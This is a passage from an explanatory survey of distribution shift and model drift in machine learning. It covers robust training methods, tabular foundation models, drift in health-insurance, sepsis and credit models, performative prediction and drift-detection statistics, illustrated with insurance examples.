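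Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) takes a more pessimistic approach. Instead of the average loss on the training distribution P, it minimises the loss under the worst distribution Q within a set distance ρ of P:

minimise over f: max { R_Q(f) : distance(Q, P) ≤ ρ }

In effect, training gives more weight to the rows the model predicts worst. A small ρ gives little protection against a large change, but a large ρ trains the model for populations that will never occur.

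Group DRO replaces this range of distributions with a list of groups and minimises the highest risk in any group. The rule it chooses depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are the two regions, the garage rule has a worst error rate of 20% and the contradiction rule has 25%, so group DRO chooses the garage rule. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes the other common choice, which makes a group of each combination of outcome and suspected shortcut. One group then contains the honest claims from independent garages. The garage rule gets all of these wrong, while the contradiction rule is still wrong for only 25% of claims in any group, so group DRO now chooses the contradiction rule. This works well, but it requires somebody to suspect beforehand that the garage is a shortcut.

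Broad pretraining keeps the ordinary objective but first trains the model on data from many sources. Fewer conditions are then entirely new to the model, and a shortcut that works in one source may fail in another. This method requires no list of suspected shortcuts, but it does not guarantee that the model will rely less on any particular one.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, pointed out that published results for such methods were hard to compare because researchers used different data, networks and tuning. Tuning is a particular problem because choosing the settings that work best in the new domain uses outcomes that the method is supposed to do without. They built a common test, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three explicit rules for choosing settings. Ordinary training, carefully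 implemented, matched the state of the art on every dataset.

In tests on PACS, a set of pictures in four styles, a model trains on three styles and has to recognise objects in the fourth. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) collects accuracies from earlier papers. Ordinary training averages 85.5%, IRM 83.5% and group DRO 84.4%. CORAL, which matches the statistics of the features across domains, reaches 86.2%. Accuracy depends far more on the new style than on the method, since ordinary training reaches 97.2% on photographs but only 79.3% on sketches.

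Later comparisons have mostly had similar results. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested alternative training objectives on recognising people's activities from phone sensors. None was significantly better than ordinary training in either of the study's two settings, and several were significantly worse in one. ERM++ came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points that was not statistically significant, but it is itself ordinary training with more careful tuning.

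These tests usually start from a network already pretrained on a large set of images, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that DomainBed's definition of the task leaves unclear whether this is allowed. If the pretraining images included sketches, sketches are not really a new domain for the network. Pretraining may therefore account for some of the performance credited to ordinary training.

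*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that when the relation between inputs and outcome differs between domains, a model that also receives information about the domain can do better than one trained on the pooled data without it. For example, an insurer could give independent garages more weight in the North than in the South. For a region with no past claims, the insurer would still need a description of the region that indicates how the relation differs there.

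### Results on tables of records

Most of these comparisons used images, whereas insurers mostly work with tables. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes/no tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay or a patient will die in hospital. For each task, they kept one part of the population out of the training data. In the voting task, for instance, models trained on data from other parts of the United States predicted who had voted in the South.

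Gardner and colleagues measured accuracy on data from the same distribution as the training data (in-distribution) and on data from a different one (out-of-distribution). The reference models were boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Their accuracy fell by between 1.3 points, for predicting income in new regions, and 34.5 points, for predicting pupils' answers in new schools. The study only included tasks where a well-tuned standard model lost a significant amount of accuracy, so these shifts are not typical.

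No method consistently beat the boosted trees. IRM, DRO and similar methods tended to have smaller gaps between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but mainly because their in-distribution accuracy was lower. A model that falls from 82% to 78% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 90% to 80%, but it is less accurate in both conditions. An insurer should therefore compare models by their accuracy under the new conditions, not by the gap.

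IRM and most related methods also need training data from at least two domains, which was available for only 10 of the 15 tasks. Methods designed to handle changes in how common the outcomes are did not remove the gaps either, and they often reduced accuracy in both conditions.

### The line between old and new accuracy

Despite these failures, improving a model's accuracy on in-distribution data usually improves its accuracy under new conditions too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many image models by their accuracy on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. On most of the shifts they studied, the points lay close to a line. This held across different types of network, hyperparameters, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The relation was closer than existing theory would predict, since bounds like the one by Ben-David and colleagues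 only limit how large the error can be under new conditions.

Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on tabular data. In-distribution accuracy and the change in how common the outcomes were together accounted for 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy. But they calculated this across different tasks as well as different models, so it partly reflects that some tasks are easier than others under any conditions. An insurer therefore can't assume that these two measures would predict 99% of the difference between two models for the same task.

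The line has exceptions, and it can even slope downward. In the fraud example, the garage rule is more accurate than the contradiction rule in the old regions but much less accurate in the new one. Trained models showed the same pattern in the experiments with coloured digits. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of images and for Camelyon17, a tissue image classification task.

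Underspecification is compatible with the line, because a line can fit models whose accuracies differ by tens of points and still leave some scatter among models with the same test score. The ordinary test score is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing between a good model and a much worse one, but it is little help in predicting which of two equally good models will perform better after a change. An insurer also cannot use the score alone to predict how accurate either model will be, because that depends on where the line lies, which nobody can measure without outcomes from the new conditions.

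Larger models are often more accurate both in and out of distribution, but not always. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) studied classifiers that learn what the inputs look like for each outcome, instead of learning only to tell the outcomes apart. Making them larger improved both kinds of accuracy on satellite images and online comments. On Camelyon17, where training data were limited, a small model did significantly better out of distribution than one 5.5 times its size.

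More varied training data can also help, but it can reduce accuracy elsewhere. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) took two pretrained models that answer questions about images and trained them further on examples of many different shortcuts. Their accuracy rose even on kinds of shortcut that were not in this training, but it fell on images without a misleading pattern.

### Pretrained models for tables

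Pretraining came to tabular data later than to images and text. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained model that uses labelled example rows to make predictions on a new table, without retraining. An insurer could give it last year's policies with their claims, and it would predict the claims for this year's policies.

Developers train most of these models on huge numbers of artificial tables, each generated by a randomly chosen system of causes and effects. They hide the outcomes of some rows and adjust the model to reduce its average loss when it predicts them from the rest of the table. The rows with hidden outcomes usually come from the same distribution as the others, so the model learns to infer a relation from examples and apply it to similar rows. This training does not prepare it for a relation that has changed since the examples were collected.

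In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine tabular foundation models in July 2026 on three tasks from TableShift. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The reported drop in ROC-AUC under distribution shift ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. It was largest when models trained on data from some income groups had to predict high blood lead levels in children from other income groups, and smallest when they predicted voting in the South.

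Models that did better in distribution also tended to do better out of distribution, as was true of older models. In the loan repayment task, however, two versions of a model called TabICL had the best scores under the new conditions despite middling scores under the old ones.

The study is small and has no boosted trees for comparison. Two of the nine models are missing from the voting task because they needed too much computing power. The in-distribution test for loan repayment has only 278 rows. Even if half of those borrowers repaid, the standard error of a ROC-AUC near 0.72 would be about 0.03, which is larger than the study's average gap of under 0.02. The paper also compares models by type of pretraining data, but it counts Google's TabFM among the models trained on real data and also describes that model's training data as synthetic, so the comparison cannot show which kind of pretraining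 is more robust.

ROC-AUC depends only on ranking, so it can fall only slightly even when a model's predictions have become inaccurate. In the clinic example, fever predicts infection with a ROC-AUC of 0.90 both before and after the epidemic, although the old probabilities become far too low. An insurer whose model ranked its customers correctly but underestimated all their claims by a third would lose a great deal of money. This may be why loan repayment had only a moderate loss of ROC-AUC here, while boosted trees lost 22.6 points of accuracy on it in TableShift. It was one of the four TableShift tasks in which the frequency of outcomes changed most.

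*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which is mainly about detecting harmful shifts, tested two recent tabular foundation models on 14 datasets and found losses of accuracy that ranged from negligible to catastrophic. Half of the datasets were originally images or text that another pretrained model had converted into columns of numbers.

*Beyond IID* (2026) tests whether tabular foundation models keep their lead over older models when the test data are not a random sample. It covers 142 datasets and 11 models, three of them tabular foundation models. Some datasets have a temporal split, where the test rows come from a later period than the training rows. Others have a grouped split, where the test rows come from groups absent from training, such as new hospitals or countries. Tabular foundation models were significantly better than all others on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched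 the best older model on another 20%.

These models ranked lower on temporal splits, grouped splits and large tables, but these conditions often occur together. Once the analysis accounted for size and other properties, only grouped splits and tables with more than 100,000 training rows significantly worsened their rank. The weakness on large tables matters for insurance because the French motor data are more than six times that size. The weakness on new groups is less certain because one of the models improved substantially when the researchers changed how they prepared grouped data.

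The result for later periods is less reassuring than it sounds because it concerns only how models rank against each other. If every model became 10 points less accurate over time, the ranking would stay the same. Several of the researchers also helped develop the models they tested, although that is less of a concern for results that count against those models.

### Pretraining on simulated shifts

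If pretraining teaches a model to assume that nothing changes, one remedy is to include changes in the artificial tables. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, did this in May 2026. Some of their tables contain a shortcut column x that depends on the outcome y in different ways in the visible and hidden rows:

- visible rows: x = λ · y + noise
- hidden rows: x = s · ρ · λ · y + noise, where s is +1 or −1 and ρ is at most 1

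When s is −1, the shortcut reverses, and when ρ is small, it nearly disappears. A model that relies on the column will then make large errors on the hidden rows, so training should teach it to rely less on such columns. Other tables include hidden common causes, shifted inputs or gradual change over time.

Bouadi and colleagues pretrained the same small model on different mixtures of tables, with the same amount of training for each, and tested each version on 52 real tasks from two standard collections. "Hybrid" tables each combine several types of mathematical relation.

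| Artificial tables used in pretraining | ROC-AUC on TabArena | ROC-AUC on OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Basic, with simulated shifts | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| Basic and hybrid | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Basic and hybrid, with simulated shifts | 0.819 | 0.806 |

Simulated shifts raised the score when the other tables were simple but lowered it when they were already varied, so part of the gain may have come from extra variety rather than from training on shifts. Robust methods in TableShift showed a similar drop. Whether the lower score comes with better performance under shift is unknown, because the standard collections do not test models under shift, and Bouadi and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

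*TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, October 2026) uses a related idea. Half of its artificial tables can mix rows from up to four related environments. Some of these environments differ in how common certain inputs or outcomes are, and others involve an intervention, which sets a variable from outside. The resulting model had the best average rank on all eleven collections of datasets in the paper's main comparison.

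In these mixed tables, though, the visible and hidden rows come from the same environments. Training teaches the model to find a relation in a varied set of examples, but not to predict for an environment that the examples leave out. An insurer entering a new region has no claims from that region to include as examples, so its problem is closer to the reversed shortcuts of Bouadi and colleagues.

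## How deployed models lose accuracy over time

A model can lose accuracy even if its owner never enters a new region or sells a new product. This drift has four possible causes: the population changes, the practices that generate the data change, people record the data differently, or the model's own predictions alter later cases and outcomes. An insurer needs to know which has happened because the remedies differ. For example, reweighting old records can correct for a new mix of customers, but not for a laboratory's decision to file a test under a new code.

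### Changes in people, practices and records

The young drivers who left a rival for the motor insurer are an example of a change in population.

*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) gives an example of a change in practice. In the records of a private US health insurer, the frequency of specialists' consultations with hospital patients fell from 0.52% to 0.35% in 2019. Among patients with congestive heart failure, it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. The researchers attribute this to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, which had stopped paying for these consultations. Heart failure is more common among Medicare patients, so it became a much weaker predictor of a consultation. This is a concept shift, even though the illness itself had not changed.

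Changes in how results are recorded can make a model look less accurate even when patients' health hasn't changed. Laboratories estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from a blood test, and a result below 60 suggests kidney disease. Between 2017 and 2018, many of the laboratories in the data switched to a new formula and recorded the results under a new code. A model from 2017 might correctly predict that a patient would have a low result, but the prediction counted as wrong if the result appeared under the new code. When Ji and colleagues merged the six codes for low results into one outcome, the 2017 model no longer did worse than the 2018 model on the 2018 data, and both had a ROC-AUC of about 0.91.

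These causes can be hard to tell apart. In 2020, claims for diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol fell, while prescriptions for common drugs to treat them rose. Ji and colleagues infer that about as many people had these conditions as before, but fewer went to routine appointments. An analyst who looked only at the diagnoses would have concluded that the insured population had become healthier.

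### Predictions that change the outcome

A weather forecast does not affect the weather, but a bank that expects a customer to default may refuse the loan or charge more for it. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced the term performative prediction in 2020 for problems where predictions influence the data. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) gives the definition: deploying a model h may change the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes to D(h). The risk of the model is then

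E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], where (X, Y) comes from D(h)

Ordinary risk is calculated over the same distribution whichever model the bank chooses. Here, changing the model h to reduce losses also changes the customers and outcomes that determine those losses.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how a loan model's predictions can make it less accurate. If the model predicts a high risk of default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely than the model predicted. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) calls this effect "outcome performativity", because the chance of default depends on both the customer and the prediction. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that warns that a patient is likely to return to hospital. Staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays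 well, so the warning looks like a mistake.

Predictions can also change who applies for a loan. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market where higher interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers in particular. The borrowers who remain are riskier, and the lender trains its next model on them.

Suppose these effects together make the actual default rate equal to 5% plus half the rate the lender predicts. The lender first predicts 6%, and each year after that it predicts the rate it observed the year before.

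| Year | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 9% |
| 3 | 9% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 9.75% |
| Eventually | 10% | 10% |

The lender's own pricing causes the whole increase in defaults, although it looks to the lender like a worsening economy. The default rates settle at 10%, where the prediction is correct. Such a model is performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the population it has produced. If each extra point of predicted defaults caused more than one point of actual defaults, the rates would keep rising.

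A stable model may not have the smallest error. In this example, predicting 10% gives an average squared error of 0.09, while predicting 0% would give 0.05, because cheaper loans would reduce the actual default rate to 5%. But a lender that charged nothing for risk would lose money, so aiming for a small error is not enough when predictions affect outcomes. The model with the smallest error is also hard to find, since existing methods require strong assumptions about how people will respond to each possible model.

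*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) points out that a typical credit dataset cannot show how people would have responded to a different rule for accepting applicants, because it comes from a single period with one fixed rule. A lender could find out by trying several rules, but to measure long-term harm it would have to use rules it expected to harm people. This is one reason researchers use simulations.

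### A yearly test on health insurance claims

Ji and colleagues measured how often a model becomes outdated within a year. They used claims from 2014 to mid-2021 for more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They looked for shifts between 2015 and 2020 in 242 outcomes: 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures. The models used more than 15,000 inputs, such as the patient's recent diagnoses, drugs and tests, to predict whether each outcome would occur in the next three months.

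Each task was one outcome in one year, and there were 1,010 tasks in total. For each one, the researchers trained a logistic regression on last year's data and another on this year's data. They then compared both models on this year's data, using records kept out of the training:

gain from updating = ROC-AUC of this year's model − ROC-AUC of last year's model

A task counted as shifted if the gain was statistically significant and greater than 0.01. The analysis also corrected for the large number of tests, so only about 5% of the reported shifts should be false alarms.

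This test can give a different result from the loss of accuracy R_Q(f) − R_P(f), which compares one model's performance under old and new conditions. In 2018, the 2017 model became worse at predicting slow blood clotting, but a new model did no better, so updating it would not have helped. For colonoscopies in 2020, the old model scored higher than it had the year before, but a new model scored much higher still. Comparing the old model only with its own past performance flagged 72 tasks, including 35 that Ji and colleagues' test did not flag, and missed 61 of the 98 that their test did.

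Those 98 tasks are 9.7% of the total, and 62 of them were in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted medical care. Of the 36 in earlier years, 32 involved laboratory results, including the kidney tests with the new code. So in a year without a major disruption, the previous year's model usually ranked patients about as well as a new one.

This result offers insurers limited reassurance. The test measures only ranking, so a model can pass it even if its probabilities are badly wrong. Insurers also often keep a model for more than a year, and small changes can add up.

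### Damage that an average can hide

A model can become much less accurate for a small group while its overall accuracy barely changes. If its error rate rises from 10% to 40% for 2% of patients and stays at 10% for everyone else, the overall error rate rises only to 10.6%, and improvements for other patients could offset even that increase.

Ji and colleagues therefore also searched for sub-populations in which the new model did better. For 93.0% of tasks, they found a significant shift in at least one. They marked each case where the new model had the smaller loss, trained a decision tree to identify such cases from the patient's inputs and outcome, and tested the resulting sub-population on separate data.

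Outcomes can help identify the group that a change affects. For example, if cancer screening starts at 45 instead of 50, doctors will find cancers in people aged 45 to 50 that they would previously have missed. The old model will underestimate the risk for these people, so the affected group is people of that age whom doctors diagnose with cancer. The search can find this group without anyone suspecting it beforehand.

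A search that uses outcomes to select a group can find one where the new model looks better even when no real shift has occurred. Suppose everyone has a 3% risk of some illness. Because of random errors in training, the old model predicts 3.1% for men and 2.9% for women, while the new one predicts 2.9% for men and 3.1% for women. Neither model is better. But if the search selects only the men who stay well and the women who fall ill, the new model gives every ill person in the group a higher risk than every healthy person, so its ROC-AUC is 1. The old model does the reverse and scores 0. Testing on separate data does not solve this, because the same selection would produce the same result.

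The 93.0% figure is therefore weak evidence that nearly every outcome had a group of patients for whom last year's model had become less accurate. An insurer also could not use such a group to decide which predictions to distrust, because nobody knows at the time of prediction who will fall ill. Groups defined by age, region or existing illness would be more useful. The general warning is still sound, because a change that reduced the overall frequency of consultations by a third reduced it by about three quarters among patients with heart failure.

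### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that makes patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn hospital staff about sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which repeatedly calculates a risk score for each patient and triggers an alert when the score is high enough.

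*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the weeks beginning three weeks before and three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Across the hospitals, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

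Part of this increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many healthier patients were missing. If none of them would have triggered an alert, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 and the share would have risen to about 14%. The 410 additional alerts must have some other cause. They could be false alarms, but the remaining patients were also sicker on average, so more of them may have needed attention. The study did not measure accuracy, so the rise in alerts alone does not prove that the model had become less accurate. Even correct alerts can be a problem if staff do not have time to respond to them.

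The Epic Sepsis Model was already performing poorly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The data ended in October 2019, and the ROC-AUC was 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The gap may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than from drift. In the university's article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

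The patient population also affects accuracy. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, another article from the university, describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

Another problem was that the model could produce a high score because doctors had already started treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis.

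| Predictions included | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

A score of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Part of the fall may be due to having less information early in a hospital stay. But the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent accuracy probably came from the doctors' own suspicions. A model that depends on what doctors order can therefore become less accurate if their habits change, although these results do not measure decay over time.

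Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. The researchers tested both at four health systems, where the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only predictions made before doctors appeared to recognize sepsis, the new version's ROC-AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90.

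This is an improvement, but the researchers collected their data soon after each health system introduced the new version, so the results do not show how long that version stays accurate. The alerts may also have influenced the results, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted both could make the patient more likely to be counted. Wong and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the rate of sepsis did not change significantly and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old version.

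Alerts can also make a model look worse. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) note in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that clinicians who respond to a prediction may prevent the outcome, in which case a useful warning counts as a false alarm.

Hospitals can avoid both effects by running the model without showing its predictions to staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version this way on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, without adjusting it to local data. The model's ROC-AUC was 0.86 when the researchers used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they checked hourly during each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By the hourly measure, the model gave about 24 false alerts for every correct one. A hospital that switched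 from one measure to the other could therefore mistake the difference for drift.

### Measured decay in credit and fraud models

Lenders face the same problem because they often use a default-prediction model for years with few changes. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) tested three such models on later borrowers and found that ROC-AUC was somewhat lower for all three. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), ROC-AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 across the test years, but the best threshold for predicting default changed from year to year.

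Stable ranking accuracy can be misleading when the share of borrowers who default changes. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016, all from the US online lender LendingClub. The models ranked the later borrowers slightly better than those from 2013, with the ranking score for boosted trees rising from 0.652 to 0.659. But the share of loans in default rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. A lender that had set its prices for the old rate would have had about 50% more defaults than it expected.

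The average gap between predicted and actual default rates was 7 to 8 percentage points on the 2016 loans. Shoeibi and colleagues then shifted the log-odds of every prediction by the same amount, so that the average prediction matched the actual default rate. This reduced the gap to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. However, the correction used the outcomes of the 2016 loans, which a lender would not have known when making the loans.

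The researchers also trained new models on the later data, as Ji and colleagues had done. These improved ROC-AUC by only 0.008 to 0.016, so the relation between the inputs and default had probably not changed greatly, though a smaller change remains possible. When the researchers artificially altered outcomes to test their method, it responded clearly only after they had changed 9.2% of them, and only for one type of model.

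The increase in defaults may be partly due to which loans the data include. They cover only loans whose outcome was known by a certain date, which is undocumented. A loan can end early in default, but one repaid on schedule stays open for years, so defaults could be overrepresented among the recent loans in the data. Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from this and how much from a real change in the borrowers.

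Fraud detection can deteriorate faster, partly because fraudsters adapt. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud models over four successive periods using the F1 score, which combines the share of fraud detected with the share of alerts that are correct. The scores fell by 24% to 30%. The model that received no updates fell from 0.27 to 0.20, but even the best retrained model reached only 0.22 in the last period, so most of the decline did not come from using an outdated model. Fraud may have become harder to detect, or it may have become rarer, which can lower the F1 score even if the model distinguishes fraud from honest transactions as well as before.

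## Detecting a shift and correcting for it

Drift can go unnoticed, so a model's owner has to keep checking for it. A motor insurer, for example, might log each application's inputs, the model's prediction and, later, any claims. Every month it would calculate a statistic that compares recent records with a reference set, such as the training data. If the statistic crossed a set level, an alarm would alert someone to look for the cause and decide whether to repair the data, adjust the model, retrain it or do nothing.

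The statistic determines which changes the insurer can notice. Inputs and predictions are available immediately, so most monitoring starts with them.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to monitor credit models. It divides an input into groups, such as age bands, and compares each group's share of the reference data, qⱼ, with its share of the new data, pⱼ:

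PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

A group adds a positive amount to the total if its share rises or falls, and nothing if its share stays the same. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the customary thresholds, under which a total below 0.1 means no substantial change and a total of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

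In the motor example, the share of young drivers rose from 20% to 50%. The index for age is therefore 0.3 · ln(0.5/0.2) − 0.3 · ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.42, which triggers an alarm. In the other version, the mix stayed the same while young drivers' claims rose, so the index is 0.

| Change | PSI for age | Alarm at 0.25? | Model that uses age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young drivers' share rises from 20% to 50% | 0.42 | Yes | Still correct |
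| Young drivers' claim frequency rises from 0.12 to 0.15 | 0 | No | Young drivers' claims are 25% above its forecast |

So the index raises an alarm when the model is still correct and does not detect the change that makes it wrong. The first alarm would be justified for the model that does not use age, because the shift makes its forecast too low. The index is 0.42 for both models because it measures only the inputs, not how a model uses them.

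Fixed alarm levels also don't adjust for the number of records. If nothing has changed, comparing n new records with a much larger reference set still gives an average index of about (k − 1)/n, where k is the number of groups. With ten groups and 100 new records, the average is about 0.09, and the index exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time by chance.

A two-sample test takes the number of records into account. It calculates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur if both sets came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With enough data, however, such tests detect changes too small to matter. If young drivers' share rises from 20% to 21% among 100,000 applications, the change is about eight standard errors, yet the PSI is only 0.0006. Both the size of a change and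 its statistical significance are therefore worth checking.

Small changes take time to detect because the test needs enough new records. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested detectors on aerial photographs from a new source, where one network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Detection generally improved as they increased the batch from 16 to 64 images, although one test worked well with 16. They counted only alarms on shifted batches, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored perfectly.

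The population stability index becomes infinite when an insurer receives its first application for a kind of car that is absent from the reference data, because the formula divides by zero. Analysts can avoid this by merging rare categories, but that may hide a new risk from the insurer's monitoring. A separate alert for new categories would be better.

### Monitoring predictions, confidence and disagreement

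An insurer can also monitor the model's average prediction, which is not affected by changes in inputs the model does not use. If the model has dozens of inputs, it may be hard to find out why this average changed. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) traces the change to particular groups using a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes/no questions. For each question, the method replaces the old share of "yes" answers with the new share, under every combination of old and new shares for the other questions, and averages the effect on the mean prediction. In one example, a model's average predicted rate of malignant breast tumours fell by 25.3 percentage points between two periods, mostly because a larger share of cases had a low score for one feature of the cell nuclei. The method explains why the predictions changed, but does not show whether they are still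 accurate.

A model's confidence gives a rough estimate of its accuracy. If it gives its chosen answers an average probability of 90%, it should be right about 90% of the time. This depends on calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, and a shift can destroy that match.

Disagreement between models is another warning sign, because when two models give different answers to a yes/no question, one of them must be wrong. *Black-box model risk in finance* (2021) suggests running simpler, handcrafted methods alongside a model and investigating any significant difference in performance. However, models with the same flaw will still agree.

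*When to Trust a PFN* applies the idea to tabular foundation models, the pretrained models that predict from example rows. Its detector, CALD, tests how easily one model can be made to disagree with itself:

1. Set aside some labelled old rows, called the anchor, and record the model's predictions for a batch of 128 new rows.
2. Adjust the final part of the model in 50 small steps towards two goals: predicting the anchor correctly and contradicting its own recorded predictions on the new rows.
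3. Measure the loss on the anchor. If the new rows resemble the old ones, the two goals conflict and the loss stays high. If they are different, the model can contradict itself without getting the anchor wrong, so the loss is lower.
4. Compare this loss with the losses from 50 batches of old rows, and raise an alarm if it falls within the lowest 5%.

If nothing has changed, the new loss is equally likely to have any rank among the 51, which limits the false alarm rate to 5% + 1/51, or about 7%.

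The researchers tested CALD on 14 datasets with shifted inputs. They classed a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points, which was true of seven datasets, and as benign otherwise. Averaging their results over each group of seven gives:

| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with the model TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with the model TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
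| Low confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Two-sample test (maximum mean discrepancy) | 94% | 83% |

CALD's advantage over the simple confidence check is modest. With TabICL, it detects about as many harmful shifts and raises somewhat fewer unnecessary alarms, but with TabPFN it misses many more harmful shifts. The researchers also chose one of its settings for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted, which an insurer would not have. When they kept that setting the same across datasets, average performance barely changed, but performance on one set of images was much worse.

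Requiring both an alarm from CALD and a drop in confidence helped more. In a further experiment with TabPFN, this reduced alarms on benign shifts from 50% to 17%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%.

### Changes that are invisible without outcomes

No detector of this kind can find a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose a detector receives old labelled data D and new inputs x₁, …, xₘ, but no new outcomes. If Q(X) = P(X), the probability of what it receives is

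Pr(D) · P(x₁) · … · P(xₘ)

This expression does not contain Q(Y|X), so it is the same whether or not the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Predictions, confidence and disagreement add no information about the change, because the computer calculates them from the same data. Therefore

Pr(alarm | the relation has changed) = Pr(alarm | nothing has changed)

A detector with a 5% false alarm rate will notice the rise in young drivers' claims 5% of the time, by luck.

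*When to Trust a PFN* confirms this experimentally. The researchers swapped the outcome labels in ten datasets without altering the inputs, which reduced accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine datasets, CALD distinguished changed batches from unchanged ones about as poorly as it did when there was no shift. It did better on the tenth only because the way the researchers sampled the rows had slightly changed the inputs.

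Recording more variables can make some concept shifts visible. If phones are distracting young drivers, data on phone use at the wheel might reveal the change before claims do, but only if the insurer had thought to record it.

### Watching errors as outcomes arrive

Once the insurer has outcomes, it can check the predictions directly. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence that errors have changed in a specified way. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses one to signal when predicted probabilities are no longer calibrated.

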